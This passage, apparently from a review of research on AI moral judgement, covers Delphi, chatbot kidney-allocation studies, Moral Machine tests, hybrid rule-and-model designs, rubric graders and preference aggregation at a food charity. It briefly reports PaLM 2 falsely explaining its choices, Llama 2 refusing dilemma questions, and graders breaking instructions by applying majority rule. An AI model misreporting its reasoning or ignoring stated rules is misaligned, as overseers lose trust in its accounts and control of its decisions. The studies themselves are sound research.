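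To test for bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people and asked Delphi about each of the 8,094 resulting statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall and zero for gender and sexual orientation, but 6.07% for economic status, a category that included both homeless and rich people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. A person might say that homeless people don't have a right to property in practice but ought to, so some of the errors in the 1.3% may be descriptions of the world rather than moral judgements. Extra training on questions that Delphi had answered badly in a public demonstration roughly halved both overall rates.

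This result is reassuring for such a direct question. It is weaker evidence about kidney allocation, where a model might answer that poor patients have equal rights and still rank a patient lower because the file mentions a homeless shelter.

### Description presented as authority

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) uses the first version of Delphi to criticise the whole idea of predicting moral verdicts from text. Some of its objections concern the data. Delphi gave the verdict "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee, so it mixed a religious rule with health advice. The situations in the data came largely from Reddit and were often only a few words long, which leaves out context that can change a verdict. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently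 in virtual reality than on paper.

Talat and colleagues mainly object that a system which answers moral questions cannot be merely descriptive. A survey finding that most people in a town would refuse to rent to Roma families describes the town. But if a landlord asks a model trained on that survey whether refusing is wrong, and it answers "it's okay", the landlord has received advice. Talat and colleagues call this the tyranny of the mean. Averaging many guesses at an ox's weight works well because the ox has a weight, but they argue that a moral question has no such measurable answer, and that the average often just reflects the status quo. People came to reject slavery through argument and dissent, and a model gives them nobody to argue with. Nobody is clearly accountable for its answer either, since the crowdworkers never judged the new case.

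Jiang and colleagues address much of this in their 2025 article. They present Delphi as a prediction of what their participants would say, don't endorse the verdicts in the Norm Bank, and write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" for everyday decisions. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we look for patterns in the moral judgements of many people. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those judgements where they are prejudiced, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi needs the same kind of correction.

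That is a fair defence of a research project, but a hospital could not use it. Once a model's output helps to decide who gets a kidney, it works as a prescription, whatever the documentation calls it. Talat and colleagues' argument, however, goes too far if it condemns all averaging. The US lung score also drew on average answers, but its weights and formulas were public, so anyone could work out why type O patients were losing and demand a correction. Delphi's judgements come from 11 billion parameters, which would give a patient who lost out nothing to contest. That seems a more serious fault than the averaging.

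A single answer also does not show how many people would disagree with it. A model like Delphi would name one patient for the pair that split participants 63 to 37, just as it would for the pair on which 99% agreed.

### Human preferences in a stronger form

Researchers have given general-purpose language models surveys that people had already taken. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) used the Moral Machine, which had asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto gave three models 50,000 randomly generated scenarios each and gave GPT-4 10,000, then estimated how much each of nine features, such as the age or number of people in a group, changed the chance that a model would spare that group.

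The models' answers mostly matched the broad human preferences for sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. GPT-4's answers showed these preferences more strongly than people's do, and also gave more weight to whether pedestrians were obeying the law. Three of the four models showed a pronounced preference for sparing women over men, which is mild in people. All four models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

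Asking a model to explain its choices was not much help. Google's PaLM 2 had a slight tendency to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked why it had done so, it often replied, falsely, that its choice would lead to fewer deaths.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, a 2024 study that kept the survey's original wording, found quite different results for two of the same models. GPT-3.5 tended to save fewer people instead of more, and Llama 2 refused to answer at all. The researchers attributed Llama 2's refusals to the original wording, which Takemoto had replaced with new descriptions of the scenarios. They suspected that GPT-3.5's results differed because Takemoto's instructions had asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", but they did not test this. If changing the instructions can reverse a preference for saving more lives, the model probably never had a stable preference.

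### The kidney study in the news

A study of how chatbots choose kidney recipients compared them with research participants "with no specified medical training", according to *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Penn State University's announcement of the results. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) misidentified this comparison group when it reported in September that chatbots choose recipients faster, more confidently and with less nuance than human doctors.

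In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) took human verdicts from three earlier experiments, including those by Freedman and colleagues and by Boerstler and colleagues. They gave the same pairs of patients to nine models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

In the first comparison, the patients in each of 14 pairs differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, and each model answered every pair 60 times. Like people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices were less predictable when it came to dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients who had fewer. People chose the less popular patient in a pair in 17.31% of their answers, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the models.

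Dickerson and colleagues compare the answers a hospital would get from consulting one model repeatedly with the spread of views among the public. This is a sound reply to the objection that comparing one model with hundreds of people is unfair because a divided group can look moderate even if nobody in it is. The tie-breaking algorithm by Freedman and colleagues, which is not a language model, has the same problem, since it picked the higher-scoring patient every time, however narrow the majority behind the score.

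The second comparison found a difference that majority rule cannot explain. It used the eight types of patient from the kidney exchange survey, who differed in age, drinking and past cancer. All the models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two types. Among the four types in between, people generally favoured the younger patient but made exceptions, for instance when that patient drank heavily and had also had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These four models behaved as if applying a rule with one condition, even though they could have taken every detail into account.

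On the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, models and people agreed about the easy cases. On the pairs designed to divide opinion, most models often chose the patient the majority had rejected. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and working hours, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity. Models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, and rewording that option as "I need more information" made little difference.

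Further training helped models predict people's verdicts. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 verdicts from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% correct. When flipping a coin was an option, the trained models learned to use it, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

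A simple decision tree trained on the same verdicts scored 77.6%, slightly more than the best language model. Each patient in this test had just three features, so the tree could use all the information available to the language model. For cases like these, a designer gains nothing from using a language model and gives up a model whose rules can be read. The argument for language models depends on how they handle cases described in prose.

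### Facts buried in a story

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a group of lay people. For each story, both groups listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks, without judging whether the conclusions were right or wrong.

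The first experiment used 12 stories from published research, which tend to make the relevant features obvious. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and every model did better on at least one. The second experiment used 12 new stories, rewritten with GPT-4o's help, that avoided morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The researchers also added answers from professional philosophers.

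Kilov and colleagues analysed the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model. For the first task, spotting what matters, the table shows the chance, calculated from the model's coefficients, that an assessor would prefer the language model's answer to the lay person's.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with buried features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
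| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying what mattered in the new stories, and the other three lost their advantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighting the features. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. A model could therefore write a persuasive justification that leaves out the most important fact, and an official who had not read the whole file might not notice.

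The reversal is less clear than it looks. The researchers chose the best of several lay answers to each story but took each model's first answer, so the models' success in the first experiment is more impressive and their failure in the second is weaker evidence against them. The models had also not seen the new stories before, but may have seen the published ones in training, so burying the facts may not explain the whole drop. The assessors were lay people, who may have judged style as well as substance. They rated the philosophers no higher than the lay respondents, which could mean that philosophers are no better at this or that the assessors could not recognise better answers.

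A cleaner test would change only the irrelevant details, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) does. In one story, a nurse wants to hire an agency to replace her family's yearly ritual for dividing up the care of elderly relatives. A second version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass, and the model has to list the morally relevant features of each version. But hardly anyone would mistake a creaking chair for a moral consideration. Hospital notes pose a harder problem, because a lost file can look purely administrative even when it matters morally.

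### Tests of newer models

Newer models agree with people on most simple verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Agreement among the people was 88.1%. These figures don't quite show that the models did as well as another person would, because predicting a majority is easier than predicting an individual. Some smaller models did much worse on questions of justice, where two scored 73%.

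The people and models in this study also gave moral grounds for their verdicts, and these differed even when the verdicts matched. Suppose a person and a model both give the kidney to patient A, the person because A has two dependents and the model because A would gain more years of life. Their verdicts would not reveal the difference until a case in which the patient with more dependents had less to gain. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also compared points that only people raised with points that only a model raised. The mix of points differed between the two sets for every model shown, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

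Some weaknesses that earlier studies found may depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. One is a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question, which could change a verdict when the question is whether an act is wrong instead of whether it is acceptable. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) split this tendency into several components. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, the three reported estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had clear biases on all three, and GPT-5.4 mini still had one at its highest reasoning level.

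Researchers often have to switch reasoning off for technical reasons, so their results may understate what a model can do. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for example, used the probability of each possible next word, which is not available after a model has reasoned. It therefore tested GPT-5.2 and four other models without reasoning, and left out Claude, which does not provide these probabilities at all. A hospital choosing a model should test it with the settings the hospital plans to use.

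A designer who wants the spread of human opinion instead of one verdict could ask a model to answer as many different people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested models in this role, and its title gives the main finding. The researchers gave each simulated person a scenario and asked for ratings of possible motives, and in October 2026 they ran the test on Claude models up to Fable 5.1. A simulated public that is kinder than the real one would mislead a designer trying to find out how much opposition a policy would meet.

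Prompting, unlike training a model on survey data, lets the designer state the moral priorities. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested how well ten small and medium-sized models follow such instructions. They wrote 90 dilemmas, including the familiar one about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Without instructions, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm. This may partly reflect reluctance to answer, because the researchers counted a refusal as choosing to do nothing.

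They then gave the models explicit rankings, such as protecting humans before animals and animals before robots. Every model responded to the instructions, but several did not follow the ranking consistently. The models followed absolute prohibitions, such as not harming anyone directly, more reliably than instructions that required comparing amounts of harm. Such a model may therefore fail to minimise deaths on a waiting list even when told to. The largest of the ten models had 26 billion parameters, and bigger ones may well follow rankings better.

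## Combining explicit rules with learned models

Written rules are easy to check, but they cannot interpret a case described in prose. A language model can, though it may not consistently follow the priorities it is given. A hybrid system uses explicit rules for part of the decision and a learned model for the rest. The designer has to settle in advance what happens when the rules and the model produce different verdicts, and the main designs differ most in how they handle this.

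| Design | What people write | What the model does | Which verdict stands in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then rank | conditions for eligibility | ranks the eligible cases | the rule's |
| Chained questions | questions taken from a theory | answers them, then gives a verdict | the model's |
| Read, then calculate | a formula | turns a description into numbers | the formula's, using the model's numbers |
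| Weighted vote | moral principles | judges the case and its parts | the side with more weight |
| Principles for a grader | a list of criteria | applies the criteria | the model's, within what the wording allows |
| Referral | a range of doubtful scores | decides outside that range | a person's, inside the range |

### A filter, a score and a referral

Designers can combine several of these. Suppose a hospital has to choose between the two kidney patients who divided opinion, and its software works like this:

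1. A rule removes any patient whose blood type is incompatible with the donor's or whose blood tests are more than 30 days old.
2. A model fitted to people's verdicts estimates the probability that people would choose patient A over patient B.
3. Above 0.65 the kidney goes to A, and below 0.35 it goes to B. A doctor decides anything in between.

Both patients pass the first step. The model scores the pair at 0.63, which is within the band of scores that go to the doctor. The band has to be symmetrical around 0.5, because otherwise the result could depend on which patient the software labelled A.

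A band like this always has an arbitrary edge. With the invented points used earlier, A leads B by 3, and each point counts as about 0.18 in the Bradley-Terry formula, which puts the edge of the band at a lead of about 3.4 points. If A stood to gain 26 years of life instead of 25, the lead would be 4, the score would be 0.67, and A would get the kidney without anyone looking at the files. One extra year hardly makes the moral question easy. A wider band would include that case, but it would take more of the doctor's time and its edge would also be arbitrary.

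The band also detects only likely disagreement between people. A score of 0.63 predicts such disagreement, which is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't show whether the file is complete. In the easy pair, where 99.2% of choices went to one patient, the model would be just as confident if the hospital had lost ten years of the other patient's records. A hospital could therefore also refer any case whose notes contain something that the model has no feature for. It would probably help if the doctor read both files before seeing the score.

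A characteristic failure of filters is that a rule can silently override the model. Suppose B's blood tests are out of date because the hospital lost B's file. The first step removes B, leaving only A, so the model never compares them. B does not get the kidney because of the lost file, which was a reason to look at B's case more carefully. The log shows an ordinary allocation, with no close score to prompt a review. To catch such cases, the hospital could have the model score excluded patients anyway and have someone check each exclusion that changed the result or prevented a referral.

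An override can be justified. Freedman and colleagues deliberately let the number of transplants override their scores for individual patients, and they explained why. An override becomes a problem when a condition written for administrative reasons ends up deciding a moral question.

### Questions taken from a theory of exceptions

A designer can write down the questions a judge ought to ask instead of writing the answer into a rule. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tried this in *When to Make Exceptions*, using 148 short cases in which someone might be justified in breaking a rule. Sixty-six of the cases were about cutting in line, and many of those came from the deli study.

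In another 54 cases, a stranger offers a man called Hank between $100 and $1 million to damage his neighbour's property, or threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. The damage ranges from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The last 28 cases were about a summer camp that forbids jumping into the pool with a big splash, because the splash ruins the pictures in a nearby art tent or the noise distracts the children there. People had judged all of these cases. For example, 88% would let the diabetic customer order first, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip the line.

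The questions came from contractualism, the view that moral decisions should rest on what the people affected could agree to. In this view, someone considering an exception to a rule thinks about what the rule is for, whether breaking it here would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. The researchers asked InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about these points one at a time, including all the earlier questions and answers in each prompt. The model gave the verdict by answering the last question, which was whether it was OK to break the rule, taking everything into account.

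With the questions, the model's F1 score rose from 53.94 to 64.47. F1 is scored out of 100 and, unlike accuracy, gives little credit for always choosing the more common answer. Accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, and a program that always answered "no" would have reached 60.8%. The model's mistakes changed more in kind than in number. Refusals to allow an exception that people would allow made up almost 99% of its errors without the questions and 67% with them. Most of the improvement came from the queue cases, where F1 rose from 42 to 62, while it hardly changed in the cases about Hank.

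Jin and colleagues also checked the model's intermediate answers. The model was best at estimating the harm an exception would do and worst at questions about the rule's purpose, where its F1 score of 36.56 was below the 41.50 for random guessing. Under some of its explanations, jumping into the pool was forbidden even when there was no art class that day. Fuller raised the same difficulty with his example of the truck on a pedestal, and the theory depends on identifying the rule's purpose correctly.

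The benefit did not carry over to GPT-4, a better model. When Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) gave it the same cases in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, it scored 83.18 without the questions, 67.01 with them, and 77.09 when it reasoned step by step in its own way. A fixed series of questions can evidently make a better model perform worse, so a designer who relies on one should test it again with every new model.

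### A model that reads and a formula that decides

Kwon and colleagues then took the verdict away from the language model. GPT-4 read each case and filled in the values of its features, and an explicit formula used those values to predict what people would say. They built three versions:

- **GPT-4 chooses the features.** It read all the cases about one rule, listed what mattered and picked a scale for each item. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to people's verdicts.
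- **Psychologists choose the features.** GPT-4 only supplied the values, and the researchers again fitted a regression.
- **Psychologists also supply the formula,** where one existed. The camp cases had none, so the researchers used a regression for those.

The formula for Hank's cases shows how little the last version leaves to the model:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

Here the cost is what it would take to undo the damage, β is the multiple of that cost at which an offer splits opinion evenly, and γ sets how sharply opinion changes around that point. If β were 2 and new windows cost $3,000, an offer of $6,000 would divide people equally. Because the principle is explicit in the formula, anyone can read it and object to it.

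| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average error in the predicted share of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 chooses the features | 83.6 | 83.3% | 10 points |
| Psychologists choose the features | 84.3 | 84.1% | 10 points |
| Psychologists also supply the formula | 84.3 | 84.1% | 11 points |
| People supply the values for the theories | 88.3 | 88.1% | 8 points |

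The hybrids were no better than GPT-4 alone at yes-or-no verdicts. That comparison may not cover exactly the same cases, because the hybrids' accuracy figures fit whole numbers of cases out of 126, not 148. The hybrids were clearly better at predicting what share of people would approve (last column), with an average error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 29 for GPT-4 alone. A designer who wants to send divisive cases to a person needs that share to identify them. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4 because the researchers fitted the hybrids' regressions to human verdicts and gave GPT-4 alone no such help.

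A second experiment described people who might switch to a powerful new fishing hook. One person using it makes little difference, but if everyone interested did so, the fish could die out. The formula compares what happens if nobody switches with what happens if everyone interested does. GPT-4 alone got half of these cases right, no better than chance, and its predicted shares were off by 44 points on average. When GPT-4 only estimated the consequences and the formula gave the verdict, every verdict was right and the average error fell to 13 points. The average error was 6 points when the formula used people's own estimates of the consequences.

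The formulas worked better with people's estimates than with GPT-4's, even though people's estimates were less accurate. GPT-4's figures for the fish matched what the researchers had intended, while people expected things to get worse before the number of users reached the dangerous level. People also tended to overestimate the cost of repairing the damage Hank might do. The formulas describe how people get from their estimates to a verdict, so correct estimates can produce a verdict that people would not give.

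A designer therefore has to choose between copying people's verdicts, including their factual mistakes, and applying people's principles to the correct facts. Applying the principles is surely better when the fact is something measurable, such as survival after a transplant. The meaning of "correct" is less clear when the feature is partly a judgement, such as whether a dog looks aggressive, because people report such features differently when they are also judging whether a rule was violated.

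Although the formula calculates the result, the model can still determine it through the numbers it supplies. If the model records "seven years, two of them because the hospital lost her file" as five years of waiting, the formula gives the patient points for only five years. The log then shows a correct calculation, even though no person decided to exclude the other two years.

### Delphi with ten principles

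The hybrid version of Delphi leaves the verdict to a vote between the model and written principles. Jiang and colleagues designed it to work in four steps:

1. GPT-3 rephrases the sentence, and other software splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the whole sentence, the rephrasings and each part.
3. Another learned model, COMET, infers likely motives and effects. Rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain, turn these inferences into further verdicts.
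4. The program finds verdicts that contradict one another, discards some of them, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi had judged the fragment "achieve a greater good" to be positive. The program discarded that verdict because it was inconsistent with the others, and judged the whole phrase negative.

The program chooses which verdicts to discard by finding the highest total of the weights of the verdicts it keeps, plus one point for each contradiction it removes. Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence and its rephrasings each have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the principles each have a weight of 1. If one verdict of weight 3 contradicts k verdicts of weight 1, and there are no other contradictions, discarding the heavy verdict gives a total of 2k and keeping it gives k + 3. The program therefore has to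 discard the heavy verdict only when k is at least 4.

The researchers chose these weights because they worked well on development data. This is a normal way to tune software, but it doesn't morally justify giving a principle against killing a third as much weight as Delphi's output for the sentence. The principles also depend on COMET to infer that somebody might die.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than the original Delphi on morally charged questions that were difficult for Delphi, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. People can also look up which verdicts the hybrid kept and change a rule that caused a mistake. To correct the original, they could only collect more examples and retrain it.

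### Written principles and a learned grader

Language models now grade student work, assess job applicants and moderate online posts by following a rubric, a written list of criteria. In this hybrid, people write the principles and the model applies them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that the model must choose one interpretation of each criterion to do this. The rubric's author can define a word that has two meanings, but a vague word with one meaning still leaves borderline cases, as Hart argued using the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The model has to decide whether the word applies in those cases.

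The other typical failure of hybrids is that the model fills in the meaning of a vague term, and the result looks as though it came from the written principle. If a grant rubric rewards "benefit to the community", the model may count a choir but not a chess club. The rejected applicant can read the rubric but can't see the interpretation that led to the rejection.

How a written policy is interpreted can make a large difference. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Clifford and colleagues in which different executors of the same written constitution agreed only 73% of the time. The paper proposes measuring a policy's ambiguity by asking a varied group of people whether it permits and whether it prohibits each of several cases. If x is the average judgement that a case is permitted, the score for that case is 4x(1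 − x), which is 0 when everyone is sure of the same answer and 1 when the group is evenly split. If nine people out of ten are sure that the policy permits a case and the tenth is sure that it doesn't, the score is 0.36.

Dong and colleagues used language models to simulate the group of readers for two large public discussions, and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Organisations may prefer vague principles because they expect more people to accept them. If the same finding holds for grant criteria or kidney policies, vague wording leaves the hard decisions to the grader and does not increase agreement.

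Clear criteria can also fail to settle a case. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied rubrics that list several criteria but not how to trade them off. They told six language models, with reasoning switched off, which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The instructions allowed a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and banned inventing weights or counting criteria. The models made no mistakes when one answer qualified as the winner or the two were equal. But in the 1,345 cases where each answer was better on at least one criterion, they still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

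The researchers then swapped the order of the two answers. In 577 instances a model picked the same answer both times, and that answer was always the one that was better on more criteria. The models behaved as if they were applying majority rule, which the instructions forbade.

Reasoning nearly eliminated this mistake when the models received the criterion scores, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgements. It helped less with real text. When GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, read the answers and the rubric gave no rule for trade-offs, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Better reasoning cannot replace a trade-off decision that the rubric's authors never made. On another set of answers, the model was explicitly told to leave conflicts undecided but still named a winner in 16 of 45.

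Pan and colleagues recommend deciding a case only when the rubric settles it. The program compares the two options' scores under every set of weights the principles allow, and names a winner only if the same option is always ahead. Suppose a hospital fixes all the invented points for the two kidney patients except those for waiting. If each year of waiting is worth w points, A's lead over B is 5 − 2w. If the hospital's principles put w between 1 and 2, A leads by 1 to 3 points and wins whatever the exact value of w. If they allow anything from 1 to 3, A's lead ranges from 3 points to −1, so the program names no winner.

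This is a better reason for referral than a score close to 0.5, because it identifies cases that the hospital's own principles leave open. Someone can then decide the case or record an extra premise, such as a narrower range for w. However, extra premises can lead to decisions that human raters disagree with more often. In one set of human ratings, allowing partial trade-offs let the program decide another 2.5% of comparisons. It disagreed with the human rater in 3.9% of these, compared with 0.9% of those it could decide without trade-offs.

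The method also needs the right scores for each criterion. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to a rater's own criterion scores and then to the average of other raters' scores. The rule's disagreement with the rater's overall verdict rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. People who share a rubric may therefore differ mainly in how they interpret the criteria.

Having several models grade the same case is a poor safeguard. *PReMISE* (2026) warns that model judges can agree on a flawed interpretation. In an experiment with Thai bar exam essays, the human examiners had split between two legitimate readings of the marking rubric. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that only one of 26 language models took the minority's reading, and it counts that model among its failures. A panel of models would have hidden the examiners' disagreement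 without resolving it.

Human graders know some things that the rubric doesn't state. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models came closest to human raters when a criterion referred to something visible in the text. They fell short when its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits, such as judging an essay against those of other language learners. The rubric's wording also matters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) showed that graders' outputs could be predicted better than chance from the rubric alone. This is partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it is a good reason to test whether rewording a criterion changes who gets the grant.

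### Two models for each person at a food charity

All of these designs combine a rule from one source with a model from another. In WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, the same people produced both. The project was for 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity's staff wanted help deciding which organisation should get each donation and were unsure how to balance efficiency against fairness.

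Twenty-three donors, recipients, volunteers and staff members each trained a model, and 15 completed all the individual sessions. In the first session, they made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients while thinking aloud. The recipients differed in travel time, size, time since the last donation, number of recent donations, and the income, poverty and food access of the people they served. The type of donation could also matter. The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's choices after finding that neural networks and decision trees predicted less well.

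In the second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor, tried it on three to five pairs, and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned model. In the third session, a researcher showed them the rule and the learned model as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through every test case in which the two disagreed with each other or with the participant. When the rule and the model conflicted, the participant decided between them.

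Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five their own rule. Many who preferred the learned model had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking, and others thought it balanced the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who preferred their rule said it handled the factors better. The learned models had picked up patterns that participants rejected, such as consistently favouring larger organisations.

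The fifth, who worked for a recipient organisation, kept his rule although it predicted only 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. He also did not trust his own answers to the comparisons, so by his standard the model's higher accuracy only meant that it was better at matching those answers.

Among the 14 people with complete test results, the learned model correctly predicted an average of 83% of 50 new choices, and the written rule 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, worse for three and equally well for one. But the test used the same kind of question as the learned models' training, and many participants had retrained their models after writing the rule, so the result can't establish that comparisons are the better way to find out what people think.

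The method also affected what people said they believed. Comparisons made many participants think of real organisations, and they found the choices emotional. Writing a rule felt more detached, and one volunteer called it "robotic". One staff member wrote a rule that favoured low-income and high-poverty areas, but in the comparisons she favoured short journeys because the choices reminded her of daily operations. She saw the rule as her ideal but still chose the learned model, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

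While writing a rule, another volunteer noticed that they had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided that size should not matter. They then tried to apply that view in a new set of comparisons, so the final learned model partly encoded a judgement that the exercise had helped to form. That seems good if the aim is to encode considered views, but it makes it harder to treat the model as a record of the volunteer's earlier views.

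The finished system used one model for each of the 23 participants and combined their rankings by a voting method called the Borda count, with staff holding 46% of the votes. It showed a human dispatcher the top twelve organisations and left the choice to them. Nearly all participants welcomed this. One staff member said that people at one place love peaches and bake pies with them, a detail that no feature in the model could represent.

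The researchers tested the algorithm's own choices on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. For each donation, a rule first removed organisations that could not take that type of food or were not open long enough that day, and the participants' models ranked the rest. The table compares the results with what human dispatchers had done. A Gini index of 0 means that every organisation received the same number of donations, and 100 means that one received them all.

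| | Human dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers did, sent more of them to poorer areas and shortened the typical trip. The more even spread did not require a moral model, since choosing recipients at random gave a still lower Gini index of 32. The dispatchers' uneven pattern also came partly from remembering organisations they had used recently, not from a policy. But random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, so that part of the result does reflect what participants said they wanted. The simulation applied only some of the dispatchers' constraints, which may have made the algorithm's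 task easier.

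## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

At the food charity, software combined the rankings of 23 people into one list, with staff holding 46% of the votes. Neither the voting method nor the 46% share came from the participants' models, so somebody had to decide both. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that voting theory cannot settle whose views count, how to measure them or how to combine them. These decisions determine whose views prevail when people disagree, so a designer who picks a formula for convenience is still making a moral choice.

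The two kidney patients who divided opinion show how much can depend on that choice. With the invented points used earlier, patient A leads patient B by 5 − 2w, where w is the points given for each year of waiting. Suppose three people think w should be 2 and two think it should be 6. The three would favour A by 1 point, and the other two would favour B by 7.

Averaging the five weights gives w = 3.6, and B wins by 2.2 points. If each person votes for the patient they would choose, A wins by three votes to two. If the hospital draws one of the five people at random and follows that person's view, A has a 60% chance of winning. The same honest answers can therefore favour either patient, depending on how the hospital combines them.

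Averaging favours B because it takes account of how far apart the views are, but it would also let one person who set w at 100 outweigh the other four. In a model fitted to choices, large weights may only mean that someone answers consistently, so averaging gives consistent people more influence than hesitant ones.

### Votes and the Borda count

When there are only two patients, letting each person's model vote is the same as following the majority. With three or more, a designer has to decide whether to count only first choices or whole rankings. Under the Borda count, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, illustrate it with two voters and three options:

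| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 ranks them b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each voter has a different favourite, and b wins because the first voter ranks it second while the second voter ranks a last.

Now suppose that three people have the first ranking and two have the second. A majority puts a first, but the Borda count gives b 7 points, a 6 and c 2. Choosing b gives the minority its favourite and the majority its second choice, which may be a fair compromise. However, the result depends on c being available. If c drops out, a beats b by three points to two. A patient could therefore miss out on a kidney because the hospital took someone off the list who was not going to get it.

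### Averaging 1.3 million people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system to answer Moral Machine dilemmas on behalf of a self-driving car. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. They fitted a model with 23 weights to each person's answers, then averaged the weights across people to get a single model, because running over a million models would take too long when a car has to decide. The system would decide only when technical fixes and the law had left the choice open.

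To check how much averaging lost, the researchers compared the single model's choices with a Borda count based on the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. This is a good result for averaging, but it doesn't test the individual models, which both methods relied on and which were each fitted to only about 14 answers. In simulations with 20 features and 30 answers per person, the fitted models picked the winner implied by people's true weights only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel out across many people, as random errors should, but a bias shared by most visitors to the website would remain.

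They also proved that once a single model of this kind represents everyone, the option with the highest average score wins under all the common voting rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result to other definitions of a winning option. But the single model treats disagreement as random variation around one shared score, and does not record whether the same people lose every time. For those people, the earlier decision to average matters more than the choice of voting rule.

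### What a minority gets from averaging

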